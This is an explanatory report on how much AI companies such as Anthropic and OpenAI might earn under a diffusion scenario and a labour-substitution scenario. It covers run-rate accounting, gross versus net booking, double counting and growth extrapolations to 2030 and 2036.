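# How much AI companies could earn if today's systems spread widely, and if AI replaces skilled professionals

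## What is being estimated, and the two scenarios

AI companies are firms, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that develop general AI models and sell access to them. They earn money from consumer subscriptions, from licenses that employers buy for their staff, and from metered use, where customers pay by the volume of work their software sends to a model. Serious estimates of yearly AI revenue around 2030 range from a few hundred billion dollars to several trillion.

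Anthropic alone reportedly aims for close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, near the bottom of that range, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*. The consultancy Bain & Company estimated in September 2026 that existing AI products could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year by 2031. The same study estimated that the industry will need about $6 trillion a year by then, as Dina (2026) reported in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*. OpenAI's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

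The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Bain's $6 trillion is the yearly revenue that would justify the spending on data centres, not a forecast of what customers will pay. Bain expected yearly spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion by 2031 and divided that by 0.25, assuming that capital spending is about 25% of industry revenue, as it tends to be at cloud providers. Assuming 40% would have given $3.75 trillion. A year earlier, Bain & Company's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) had put the required revenue at $2 trillion a year by 2030. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, instead worked backwards from share prices. To support their spring 2026 valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic together would need revenue of between $733 billion and $2.79 trillion a year after ten years,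 depending on the discount rate and the cash margin.

Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market, the yearly revenue it would have if it won every possible customer, exceeds $30 trillion. This is the largest figure in circulation, and it is an upper limit on what the company could earn.

With the targets and ceilings set aside, most of the remaining gap comes from different assumptions about what AI can do, how much people use it and what they pay for it. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) examines the first two in forecasts of economic growth. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, because he thinks it will handle tasks with a clear measure of success and contribute little to the rest. Anton Korinek, who assumes models will keep progressing to harder tasks, has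 scenarios in which GDP grows by up to 18% a year. (The gap per year is about 250-fold. AI Frontiers puts it at 25-fold because it compares a ten-year total with a yearly rate.) On how much people will use AI, economists at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, stress the obstacles of licensing, liability and inertia, while Goldman Sachs expects capital to overcome them wherever AI is profitable.

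Price gets less attention in growth forecasts, but it matters just as much for revenue. Peterson uses a benchmark price of $240 a year for a business seat. For an employee earning $80,000, that is 0.3 cents per dollar of wages. A seller of finished work who charged 10 cents per dollar of wages would collect $8,000 for the same employee's output, about 33 times as much from the same number of customers.

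### The two scenarios

In the diffusion scenario, AI capabilities stay near their late-2026 level while use spreads across the economy over about ten years, until roughly 2036. Products may still improve by being better fitted to their uses, as long as their underlying ability stays the same. *AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) notes that even after a significant slowdown in progress, firms could gain capability from new ways of integrating AI and building products on it.

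In the substitution scenario, AI systems do the work of skilled professionals from start to finish, so buyers can purchase AI work instead of labour. AI work counts as a substitute if a client can hand over a brief and get back usable, finished work without anyone paying a professional to do, steer or repair any part of it. The client may still inspect the result, as they would a contractor's work.

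One hard case is an agent (an AI system that carries out a chain of steps on its own) that does 80% of a lawyer's tasks. The agent researches and drafts, while the lawyer meets the client, decides the strategy, corrects the drafts and is responsible for the outcome. This is assistance because the client still cannot get the matter finished without the lawyer, even if the firm now needs two lawyers where it once employed ten. If systems of today's ability can do this work, it belongs to the diffusion scenario.

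Job losses do not distinguish the two scenarios. When the Government Office for Science revised its own scenarios, it treated how widely people use AI separately from how AI affects their jobs. In one of its five scenarios, AI progress slows but considerable job displacement still occurs. In another, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks, yet people remain "in the loop" for most of the work and many new roles appear.

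Small changes to the lawyer's case can change which scenario it fits. If doing the 80% requires an agent better than any on sale in 2026, the case fits neither scenario, because capabilities have passed today's level but the agent still can't do the whole job. The mid-2030s could easily look like that, and an estimate for such a world should fall between those for the two scenarios. If the agent can do everything and a lawyer remains only because a court requires a licensed signature, the agent's capability meets the substitution test, but the court's rule limits its use and so holds back revenue. The 80% also needs careful interpretation, because tasks differ in length and value. Four-fifths of the tasks on a list of duties might take up a third of the working week.

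The diffusion scenario holds AI capability at today's level and assumes that the spread takes ten years. It leaves open how much of the possible use happens by the end of that period, what buyers pay, and how far competitors push prices down. Ten years is fast by precedent, since AI Frontiers gives 40 years for electrification and 20 for computerisation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes both sides of the dispute over speed. Those who expect slow diffusion say that sign-up counts mislead, and that the right measure is how deeply firms build AI into their operations. Those who expect fast diffusion reply that future systems may overcome the obstacles to their own deployment. That reply carries less weight here because the diffusion scenario excludes the abilities those systems would need.

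The substitution scenario assumes a fixed level of AI capability, much higher than today's, and gives no date for reaching it. It leaves open how much work buyers would hand over to AI, what they would pay for it, and what would happen to the people who used to do that work. Neither scenario is assigned a probability.

### Revenue, profit, value and GDP

Suppose a firm pays $10 for AI and saves $100 in labour costs as a result. The AI company's revenue is $10. If computing and electricity for the job cost it $6, it has $4 left for research, salaries and profit. The buyer is $90 better off, and may pass some of that on to its customers through lower prices.

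The effect on GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year, depends on what the replaced worker does next. If she finds another job of equal worth, the economy produces roughly $100 more. If she stays idle, the firm produces the same amount as before and GDP hardly changes. The $10 the firm pays for the AI does not by itself determine the change in GDP, because GDP counts only the value each firm adds to the inputs it buys, and the AI is one of those inputs.

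Published figures mix these quantities freely. Kachwala and Mishra, in a Reuters round-up, listed several of them together:

- McKinsey's 2023 estimate of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion is value delivered across dozens of business uses.
- Morgan Stanley's $920 billion is a yearly net benefit to the companies in the S&P 500 share index, if all of them adopt AI fully.
- PwC's $15.7 trillion, from 2017, is a contribution to the world economy in 2030, and $9.1 trillion of it comes from effects on consumption.

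*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses Goldman Sachs's figure of almost $7 trillion for its "widespread adoption" scenario. That figure is an increase in yearly world GDP over ten years. Bain & Company's *AI puts $4.7 trillion of profits at stake* (2026) concerns the profits of business in general up to 2035. None of these figures is a forecast of what AI companies will earn. If sellers received ten cents for each dollar of benefit, as in the example above, McKinsey's range would imply revenue of $260 billion to $440 billion, but the share sellers actually keep is a separate question.

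Revenue figures also differ in whose revenue they cover. S&P Global (2026) projects that AI infrastructure revenue will grow from $337 billion in 2025 to $1.2 trillion by 2030, but that money goes to the firms that supply the infrastructure. Adding it to AI companies' revenue would count many dollars twice, because AI companies spend much of what customers pay them on this infrastructure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts only what a company earns from outside customers with its own models. That includes Google's sales of access to its Gemini models but excludes the rent it collects on servers. OpenAI and Anthropic get most of the attention because of their size. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what those two do, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

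### The formula

One formula serves both scenarios:

revenue = W × s × a × p

W is the wage bill, the total yearly pay of a group of workers, usually everyone who does knowledge work. Knowledge work is done mainly by thinking, writing, calculating and communicating, and could in principle be done at a computer. The variable s is the share of that work that AI can do or assist, and a is the share of that work for which people actually use it. The price ratio, p, is what the buyer spends on AI for each dollar of wages paid for the work it does or assists.

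As an example with invented values, suppose an accounts department has a wage bill of $1 million. AI can help with half the work (s = 0.5) and the staff use it for 60% of that half (a = 0.6), so it is used on work worth $300,000 in wages. If the AI only assists and the firm spends 5 cents per dollar of those wages, the AI company receives $15,000. If the AI replaces the labour and the firm pays 30 cents per dollar, the AI company receives $90,000 and the firm saves $210,000. The same expression covers both cases, provided W stays at what the work would have cost without AI. Replacement removes wages from the payroll, so using the actual wage bill would shrink the estimate as the AI took over more of the work.

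Because the factors multiply, moderate disagreements about each one compound. For every $10 trillion of wages, values of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05 for s, a and p give $20 billion a year. Values of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.25 give $1.6 trillion, 80 times as much, although no single factor is more than five times larger. In the lawyer's case, going from 80% of the work to all of it raises s by only a quarter. If substitution brings far more revenue than assistance, most of the increase must come from a and p, as clients hand over whole matters and the seller can set its price against a salary.

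Anthropic reportedly bases its $30 trillion figure on all the work that AI models could complete, which is roughly W × s in the formula. That amount would equal revenue only if a and p were both 1, meaning that every buyer used AI for everything it can do and paid as much for it as for people. To earn all of that revenue, Anthropic would also have to win every sale from its rivals.

Strictly, the formula gives what buyers spend on AI for work. When an application firm, such as a maker of legal software, buys model access and resells it inside its own product, the AI company receives only part of what the customer pays. To estimate that part, Peterson multiplies total customer spending by the fraction that model providers receive.

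The formula omits entertainment and other private use, advertising, and new products, including work that nobody would commission at the prices people charge. These omissions could be large. In Bain's estimate, revenue from existing products falls at least $4.2 trillion short of the $6 trillion. The firm looks for about $1.5 trillion of the gap in chatbots that carry advertising ($100 billion to $200 billion or more), self-driving vehicles and other industrial automation ($400 billion), and robots and simulations ($900 billion). That leaves about $2.7 trillion for products that do not yet exist. Quinn (2026) therefore argues in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout* that AI must do more than boost productivity to justify the investment. An estimate based on wages should list consumer and advertising income separately, and is of very little use for predicting revenue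 from products that nobody has invented yet.

### A scale for the numbers

Nolan gives world GDP as $120 trillion and US GDP as $32.5 trillion. The International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, puts labour's share of world income at a little over half, so world labour income is roughly $60 trillion. This includes the earnings of farmers, shopkeepers and others who work for themselves. Wages for knowledge work are only part of that total.

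According to their annual reports, Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia had combined revenue of a little over $2 trillion in their 2025 financial years. Smaller listed firms bring the US technology sector's total to very roughly $3 trillion. Amazon accounts for a large share of this, and most of its sales are retail.

| Yardstick | Yearly size | $1 trillion of AI revenue as a share of it |
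|---|---|---|
| World GDP (Nolan) | $120 trillion | 0.8% |
| World labour income | about $60 trillion | 1.7% |
| US GDP (Nolan) | $32.5 trillion | 3.1% |
| Listed US technology sector | roughly $3 trillion | about a third |

Bain's $6 trillion would be 5% of today's world GDP and about twice the present sales of the whole listed US technology sector. Jassem (2026) points out in *Just how big is $6 trillion?* that it is also larger than every national economy except those of the United States and China. That comparison makes the AI industry look slightly too large, because revenue includes payments to suppliers, which GDP does not count twice. Anthropic's $30 trillion is about half of what everyone on Earth earns by working.

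## Measuring what AI companies earn now

Every projection multiplies a starting figure, so an error in today's revenue carries through to every later year. In the autumn of 2026, news outlets published figures of $50 billion and $70 billion a year for OpenAI's revenue within ten days of each other. If $50 billion is right, a projection that starts from $70 billion will be 40% too high in both 2030 and 2036, even if its growth rate is correct.

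### Anthropic's filed revenue

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable, because a company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to publish its accounts. Anthropic did so on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the filing that revenue was $41 million in 2023 (the first year of sales), $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025.

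Most of the quarterly figures below also come from Rijo, some calculated by subtraction. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the figure for late 2024, and *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the one for the latest quarter.

| Period | Revenue | The same pace for a full year |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | $197 million | $0.8 billion |
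| January to March 2025 | $376 million | $1.5 billion |
| April to June 2025 | $787 million | $3.1 billion |
| July to December 2025 (two quarters) | $3.42 billion | $6.8 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion |
| July to September 2026 | about $17.0 billion | about $68 billion |

Other sources give slightly different revenue figures for the last quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses $16.8 billion, which the press had reported before the financial accounts were ready. Cape Fear Advisors calculated $16.9 billion from Anthropic's first disclosure, which said only that the quarter's revenue was 86 times that of late 2024. The differences are too small to affect a forecast.

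### How a run rate works

AI companies are growing so fast that their quarterly accounts, published weeks after the quarter ends, are already out of date. Companies therefore quote run rates, which project a year's revenue from recent sales. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage charges by 13 (to cover 364 days) and one month of subscriptions by 12, then adds the two. Usage is easier to compare across 28-day periods, which always include four of each weekday, than across calendar months, which vary in length and number of weekends.

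Anthropic reported a run rate of $81 billion for 31 October 2026. As a hypothetical example, $5.4 billion of usage charges over 28 days and $0.9 billion of subscription payments for a month would produce that total, since 13 × 5.4 + 12 × 0.9 = 81. According to EconoTimes, the company cautions that the figure is based on internal data that no outsider has verified, and that it is neither revenue under US accounting rules nor a forecast.

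Over the previous twelve months, Anthropic had earned only a little over half its $81 billion run rate. It earned $33.2 billion in the nine months to the end of September. Revenue for the last quarter of 2025 has to be worked out from the $3.42 billion earned in the second half of that year. Cape Fear Advisors observe that revenue rose by more in each quarter in the filing than in the one before, which is only possible if the last quarter of 2025 brought in between $2.0 billion and $2.2 billion. The twelve months to 30 September therefore come to about $35 billion. Moving the window forward a month adds roughly $6.9 billion for October 2026 and removes about $0.6 billion for October 2025, which brings the total to a little under $42 billion.

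The gap depends on how fast a company is growing. If revenue grows steadily by a factor G each year, then

run rate ÷ revenue of the past year = ln(G) ÷ (1 − 1/G)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a firm growing 20% a year the ratio is 1.09, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. It is 1.39 for a firm that doubles each year, 1.65 for one that triples and 2.56 for one that grows tenfold.

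A forecaster can start from either measure but must use the same one throughout. If October's pace held through December, Anthropic would book about $53 billion in revenue for 2026. Calling the $81 billion "2026 revenue" would overstate the year by about half, and applying a calendar-year growth rate to it would carry the error into later years.

Firms also base their run rates on different periods. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) notes that a run rate can be based on a quarter, a month or even one day, and that OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its own. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI adds income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of usage. The usage part is less reliable because most subscribers will pay again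 next month, but a company that spent heavily on one large job, such as rewriting an old program, will not repeat it thirteen times a year.

### OpenAI: $50 billion or $70 billion

OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so its figures reach the public through investors and unnamed sources. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) traces how they changed. In mid-August, reports put the run rate above $40 billion. That included money from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to Azure cloud customers, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. On 29 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported almost $70 billion. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that the run rate had been approaching $50 billion at the end of September. A day later, Bloomberg reported about the same figure as Mills, $70 billion, but as the run rate OpenAI expected to reach by the end of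 the year.

The initial $70 billion figure has two explanations. Mills's follow-up, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), attributes it to an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's accounting method, for investors who wanted to compare the two companies. The Information, which Dina cites, attributes it to one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's finance chief said that the run rate had grown 70% during the third quarter. Adding 70% to the $40 billion reported in August gives $68 billion, but this would count some of the growth twice because August is halfway through the quarter.

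On OpenAI's own accounting, its revenue for July to September is consistent with an annual run rate of $50 billion but not $70 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, puts that revenue at about $10 billion, and GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) puts it just above that. A run rate that rose 70% over the quarter to reach $50 billion would have started near $29 billion and averaged about $39 billion, producing $9.7 billion in revenue over the three months. The same rise to $70 billion would have produced about $13.6 billion.

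The run rate was still the same at the end of November, about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Forlini cites.

### Gross and net booking

Many customers buy AI models through a cloud platform, such as Amazon's or Google's, where they already have an account. Anthropic records the full amount these customers pay as revenue and lists the cloud provider's cut as an expense, a method called gross booking. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which is called net booking. In Mills's example, a customer pays $100. If the cloud provider takes $20, Anthropic reports $100 in revenue and OpenAI reports $80, although each keeps $80.

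Both methods comply with US accounting rules. Accounting professor Francine McKenna told Mills that the choice depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

The size of the distortion depends on how much a company sells through cloud providers and how much of each sale they keep. If 40% of Anthropic's sales went through them and they kept a quarter of each sale (both numbers are invented), net booking would lower its run rate from $81 billion to about $73 billion. Converting OpenAI's figure to gross could change it much more. If its partners passed on only 20 cents of each dollar customers spent, $5 billion of income from them would represent $25 billion of customer spending, and the conversion would add $20 billion to OpenAI's figure.

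Adding $81 billion and $50 billion therefore gives only a rough total of about $130 billion in annualized revenue for late 2026, based on each company's own accounting method. The total would be higher if both booked revenue gross. Gross revenue is the better basis for an estimate built on wages, because the price ratio measures what buyers spend. Net revenue is closer to what the companies can spend on research, staff and computing.

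### Double counting

A customer's dollar can pass through several firms, and each reports it as revenue. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for legal software. The software maker spends $40 of that on access to an AI company's model, which it buys through a cloud firm. The AI company records the full $40 as revenue, then pays the cloud firm an $8 sales fee and $20 for computing. The software maker reports $100, the AI company $40 and the cloud firm $28. Together they report $168 of AI revenue, though the law firm spent only $100.

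Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, out of revenue of about $17 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Much of that spending is revenue for cloud firms. Rijo points out that Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing, resell its models and own stakes in it. When those stakes gain value, they record the gain as investment income, even though it isn't money that customers spent on AI. In one quarter of early 2026, Amazon booked more income from its Anthropic investment than from its whole advertising business.

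Exponential View, a technology research newsletter, estimates that the whole generative AI industry had annual revenue of about $175 billion as of June 2026. The estimate is deduplicated, meaning it counts each customer dollar once. You and Bye (2026) cite it in *An update on AI's most important number* and describe the market as approaching $200 billion by late August. They do not explain how Exponential View removed the duplicates, so the total is only a rough guide to the industry's size.

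The industry total can at least be compared with the companies' own figures. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) puts Anthropic's run rate at $47 billion in late May, and it reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Adding a value between those two for the end of June to the $29 billion worked out above for OpenAI gives roughly $85 billion, or about half of the industry total. You and Bye put every other specialised model developer below $1 billion a year, at least on figures from late 2025 or 2026, so most of the other half must go to application firms and to large technology companies that sell AI alongside many other products.

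### Google, Microsoft and Chinese firms

Large technology companies rarely report AI revenue separately, so Epoch AI estimated Google's sales of its own models from web visits, app downloads and numbers of users. It assumed that Google earned about as much per user as OpenAI and Anthropic did, give or take a factor of five. Its estimates for 2023 and 2024 differed from other public estimates by 48% to 85%. Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, reported £1.5 billion of revenue for 2023, but this was money that other companies in the same group paid it for research, so the figure doesn't measure sales to outside customers.

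Microsoft's AI sales reportedly ran at $13 billion a year in January 2025. That figure predates most of the growth described here, so sales are probably much higher now. The $13 billion includes sales of OpenAI's models through Azure and the Copilot assistant, so adding it to OpenAI's revenue would count some of the money twice.

Revenue from AI inside a company's own products is even harder to measure. Google places AI-written answers at the top of many search results and sells advertising on the same pages, but it would have sold much of that advertising anyway. AI's contribution is the difference between what Google earned and what it would have earned without the feature, and the second number doesn't appear in any accounts. Epoch AI notes that this income might be much larger for Google than its AI sales to outside customers.

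Bundles cause a similar problem. If a software maker adds an AI assistant to a $30 office package and raises the price to $33, it could fairly count $3 as AI revenue. It could also count the full $33, on the grounds that every customer now has the assistant.

OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter, so the tenth of their revenue that China's six leading firms earn would be in the region of $11 billion a year. Epoch AI lists five ways in which these firms make money:

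- consumer apps
- access to models
- projects for businesses and governments
- licensing fees
- indirect gains in cloud computing and advertising

The indirect gains are as hard to isolate as Google's.

When a firm publishes how much its models are used but not what it earns, usage can set an upper limit on revenue. In early 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reported that its Doubao models produced 4 trillion tokens (pieces of text, typically a little shorter than a word) a day. Epoch AI multiplied that by the list price of the best Doubao model and got $220 million a year. Actual revenue was probably lower, because most of the tokens came from a free app and some from a cheaper model.

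### Where the money comes from

Anthropic earns revenue from metered usage and subscriptions. It sells no advertising, and Rijo found no sign in the filing that it plans to. The investment site inter.capital ranks usage fees first, ahead of fixed-rate contracts with large businesses and consumer subscriptions that start at $20 a month. That order is plausible given Anthropic's many large customers. EconoTimes reports that more than 11,900 customers each generated at least $100,000 in revenue for the company in the year to September 2026, and about 250 of them generated at least $10 million each.

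Coding tools are behind much of the growth. Patience attributes the rise from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May mainly to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and to adoption by businesses. Customers can pay for coding tools through subscriptions or usage fees, so a table that listed coding tools beside subscriptions and usage would count the same money twice.

OpenAI started with consumers and has moved toward businesses. Blake reports that business customers supplied more than half of its revenue for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, and credits coding agents, among other products, for the shift. Consumers therefore brought in somewhat less than $5 billion in those three months. OpenAI also sells advertising. A spokesperson told Forlini that this business is "scaling rapidly" but gave no amount, so any estimate of current advertising revenue would be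 a guess.

Models that Anthropic had released within the previous six months earned over 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That revenue would not all disappear in the diffusion scenario, where models stop getting much better, because customers who now switch to the newest model would mostly keep using the current one. But nearly all the revenue in today's figures comes from a period of rapid improvement, so the figures don't measure how much customers would spend without it.

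### Checking a reported figure

- Find out whether the number is money earned over a stated period or a run rate. For a run rate, look for the date and the length of the window.
- Compare a run rate with four times the latest quarter's revenue. It should be higher if the company is growing, but only by as much as the growth can explain.
- Check whether the company books cloud sales gross or net before comparing it with a rival.
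- Look for income that has since ended, such as OpenAI's share of Azure sales.
- Trace the number to its origin. A filing is better evidence than a remark to investors, and an investor's own estimate is weaker than either.
- If the figure covers several firms, ask whether any of them are paying each other.
- For a company that sells many other things, ask how it decided which revenue to call AI.

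## Extending the growth trend, and where it misleads

The simplest way to forecast revenue is to take the latest figure and multiply it by a growth factor for each year ahead. This needs no theory of what AI can do or who will buy it. To find the recent growth factors, You and Bye added the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Period | Combined run rate at the start | Combined run rate at the end | Growth factor per year |
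|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $6.5 billion | 3.1 |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion | $30 billion | 4.7 |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion | $105 billion | 7.5 |

The last row covers only part of 2026, when the total grew by a factor of 3.5, and the factor of 7.5 assumes the same pace for a full year. Applying the 2024 factor to 2025 and 2026 would have given a forecast of about $62 billion for the end of 2026, less than half of what the two companies now earn.

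You and Bye combine the companies because Anthropic started far behind OpenAI and then overtook it. If a bank moves $100 million of spending from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic grows without any growth in the market. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025, and another two years at that rate would take it from $81 billion to more than $6 trillion. Combining the figures removes the effect of customers moving spending between the two companies, but still counts revenue taken from Google or smaller developers as growth. The total also mixes revenue that Anthropic books gross with revenue that OpenAI books net, but this has little effect on growth. Lowering Anthropic's figures by 10% throughout would reduce the 2026 increase from 3.5 times to 3.4 times.

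Growth has slowed a lot since August. The combined run rate was about $131 billion at the end of October, up 25% in roughly three months. A full year at that pace would multiply revenue by 2.4. The true pace was probably a little higher, because OpenAI's August figure included income from Microsoft that had already stopped.

### Two paths to 2030

A combined run rate of $150 billion for Anthropic and OpenAI is a reasonable starting point for the end of 2026. In *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, Ehsan (2026) calculates that Anthropic's run rate rose by about $10 billion in October. Two more months of the same growth would bring it to about $100 billion, and OpenAI would add the other $50 billion if its revenue stayed flat.

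| End of year | Faster path | Factor | Slower path | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $150 billion | | $150 billion | |
| 2027 | $450 billion | 3 | $300 billion | 2 |
| 2028 | $900 billion | 2 | $450 billion | 1.5 |
| 2029 | $1.35 trillion | 1.5 | $585 billion | 1.3 |
| 2030 | $1.76 trillion | 1.3 | $702 billion | 1.2 |

The falling factors reflect how You and Bye expect a maturing industry to slow, from tripling to doubling, then to 50% a year, then to the 20% or 30% typical of large technology companies. Both paths contain the factors 2, 1.5 and 1.3. The faster path has an extra year of tripling at the start, and the slower one has an extra year of 20% growth at the end. The faster path's result is therefore 2.5 times the slower one's (3 divided by 1.2), so the choice between $700 billion and $1.76 trillion depends on whether revenue will triple once more.

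These are run rates at the end of each year, so the money earned during 2030 would be lower, at about $1.54 trillion on the faster path and $640 billion on the slower one. Starting from today's roughly $130 billion instead of $150 billion would lower every figure by 13%.

The method is much less informative about 2036, when the diffusion scenario ends, because three years of revenue data don't help us choose between 5% and 20% annual growth for the 2030s. The slower path would reach about $940 billion by 2036 if growth after 2030 were 5% a year, while the faster path would reach $5.2 trillion if it were 20%.

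### Why tripling cannot last long

Revenue that triples every year grows roughly tenfold every two years, so $100 billion becomes $100 trillion in six years. At that rate, You and Bye calculate, AI revenue would match today's world economy in about 2032. They call the calculation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast.

*AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, contains a similar calculation. Revenue starts at $20 billion and grows 4.1-fold a year, reaching $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The two dates are close, but both calculations use Epoch AI's revenue data, so they are hardly independent. The group gives revenue trends some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work. It also notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

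You and Bye conclude that either growth slows within six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy. Revenue that tripled each year from $150 billion would be very large relative to the economy well before 2032. It would reach about $4 trillion in late 2029, more than the present sales of the whole listed US technology sector; $12 trillion in late 2030, a tenth of today's world GDP; and $36 trillion a year later, more than the US economy produces. A forecaster who assumes even four more years of tripling therefore needs to explain how the economy itself would change and where the computing capacity would come from.

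### How fast earlier companies grew

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's plans with the growth of earlier companies. OpenAI expected $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and planned to multiply it by 2.3, 2 and 1.6 over the next three years, to reach about $100 billion in 2028. Epoch AI found seven US companies in the past fifty years whose revenue had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. Tesla and Meta took seven years, Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight, Walmart took nine and Google took ten. Their median growth factor was 1.3 a year. ByteDance, in China, took five years.

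Very few large companies had even doubled in a single year. Among US companies with more than $10 billion of revenue, Epoch AI found three:

- Nvidia doubled twice in a row, starting from about $28 billion.
- Gilead Sciences went from $11 billion to $25 billion in 2014 on the strength of a new hepatitis C drug.
- Cheniere Energy went from $16 billion to $33 billion in 2022, when natural gas prices jumped.

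Revenue at Gilead and Cheniere levelled off and fell over the following two years. The search relied largely on asking AI models, with manual spot checks, so it may have missed some cases.

Epoch AI judged that OpenAI would probably miss its target, because companies usually don't grow that fast. It noted, however, that OpenAI was tripling its revenue each year and could slow down somewhat without falling short, and that companies had been reaching $100 billion faster in recent decades. A rough calculation also suggested that there was enough demand. If work that people can do remotely makes up 20% of a $110 trillion world economy, and AI raises its productivity by 10%, the gain is $2.2 trillion a year. A seller that kept a tenth of the gain would earn $220 billion.

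OpenAI has so far kept up with that plan. Its run rate was about $21 billion at the start of 2026 and $29 billion at the end of June, which implies about $12.5 billion of revenue in the first half. Adding $10 billion for the third quarter and $12.5 billion for the fourth, assuming a flat run rate, gives about $35 billion for the year, against a planned $30 billion. The plan calls for $60 billion in 2027, only 20% above the current run rate. But even that increase is uncertain, because the run rate has not risen since September.

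Anthropic, which was not the subject of the comparison, has grown far faster than any company in it. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and will be about $53 billion in 2026 if October's pace holds. If its 2027 revenue were a quarter higher than its October run rate, it would pass $100 billion. Booking revenue gross inflates these figures, but by far too little to explain why Anthropic grew so much faster.

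Earlier companies were therefore a poor guide to how fast an AI company could grow from $10 billion. They may be a better guide to what happens next, because the highest starting point for a doubling that Epoch AI found was around $60 billion. Both paths to 2030 require at least a doubling from $150 billion, although that growth would be split between two companies.

### The slowdown at Anthropic

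Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.6 over a year, but the company added $5.4 billion in the third quarter, down from $6.8 billion in the second. Cape Fear Advisors note that the dollar increase had not shrunk in any earlier quarter in the filing.

Price cuts explain a small part of the slowdown. Anthropic reported that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without the price cuts and discounts, growth would have been about 52%.

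Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's models, which he thinks had become weaker relative to its rivals' models. Customers disliked several versions of its Opus model, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and there were problems with how Anthropic's Fable model retains customer data. He also mentions claims that usage is seasonally low in the third quarter, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth. OpenAI's run rate rose by about 70% in the third quarter, which fits the idea that some spending moved from Anthropic to OpenAI.

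The monthly figures also give some support to a seasonal explanation. Anthropic's run rate was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July. Ehsan calculates that it was about $71 billion at the end of September, a rise of only 9% in two months. It then rose 14% in October. One month is weak evidence, and Anthropic warns in its filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

Estimates of how much Anthropic will earn over the next year depend heavily on how one reads this slowdown. In late October, Cape Fear Advisors projected $82 billion if the slowdown continues and $193 billion or more if growth matches any of eight rates they measured from the filing. Projecting forward from the third quarter's $16.96 billion and adding up the four quarters from October 2026 to September 2027 reproduces both numbers.

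For the higher figure, each quarter is 47% larger than the one before:

24.9 + 36.5 + 53.6 + 78.6 = $193.6 billion

For the lower figure, the growth rate itself keeps shrinking. It fell from 144% to 47%, or to about a third of its previous value. Repeating that step gives growth of 15%, 5%, 1.6% and 0.5%:

19.5 + 20.5 + 20.8 + 20.9 = $81.7 billion

The arithmetic is sound in both cases, but the lower estimate now looks too low. It implies revenue of $19.5 billion for the last quarter of 2026. If revenue stayed at October's level through December, the quarter would bring in about $20.4 billion. Anthropic published October's run rate only in November, after Cape Fear Advisors had made their estimate. To earn only $82 billion over the year, Anthropic would now have to stop growing almost completely. That could still happen, because customers who pay by usage can cut their spending as quickly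 as they raised it.

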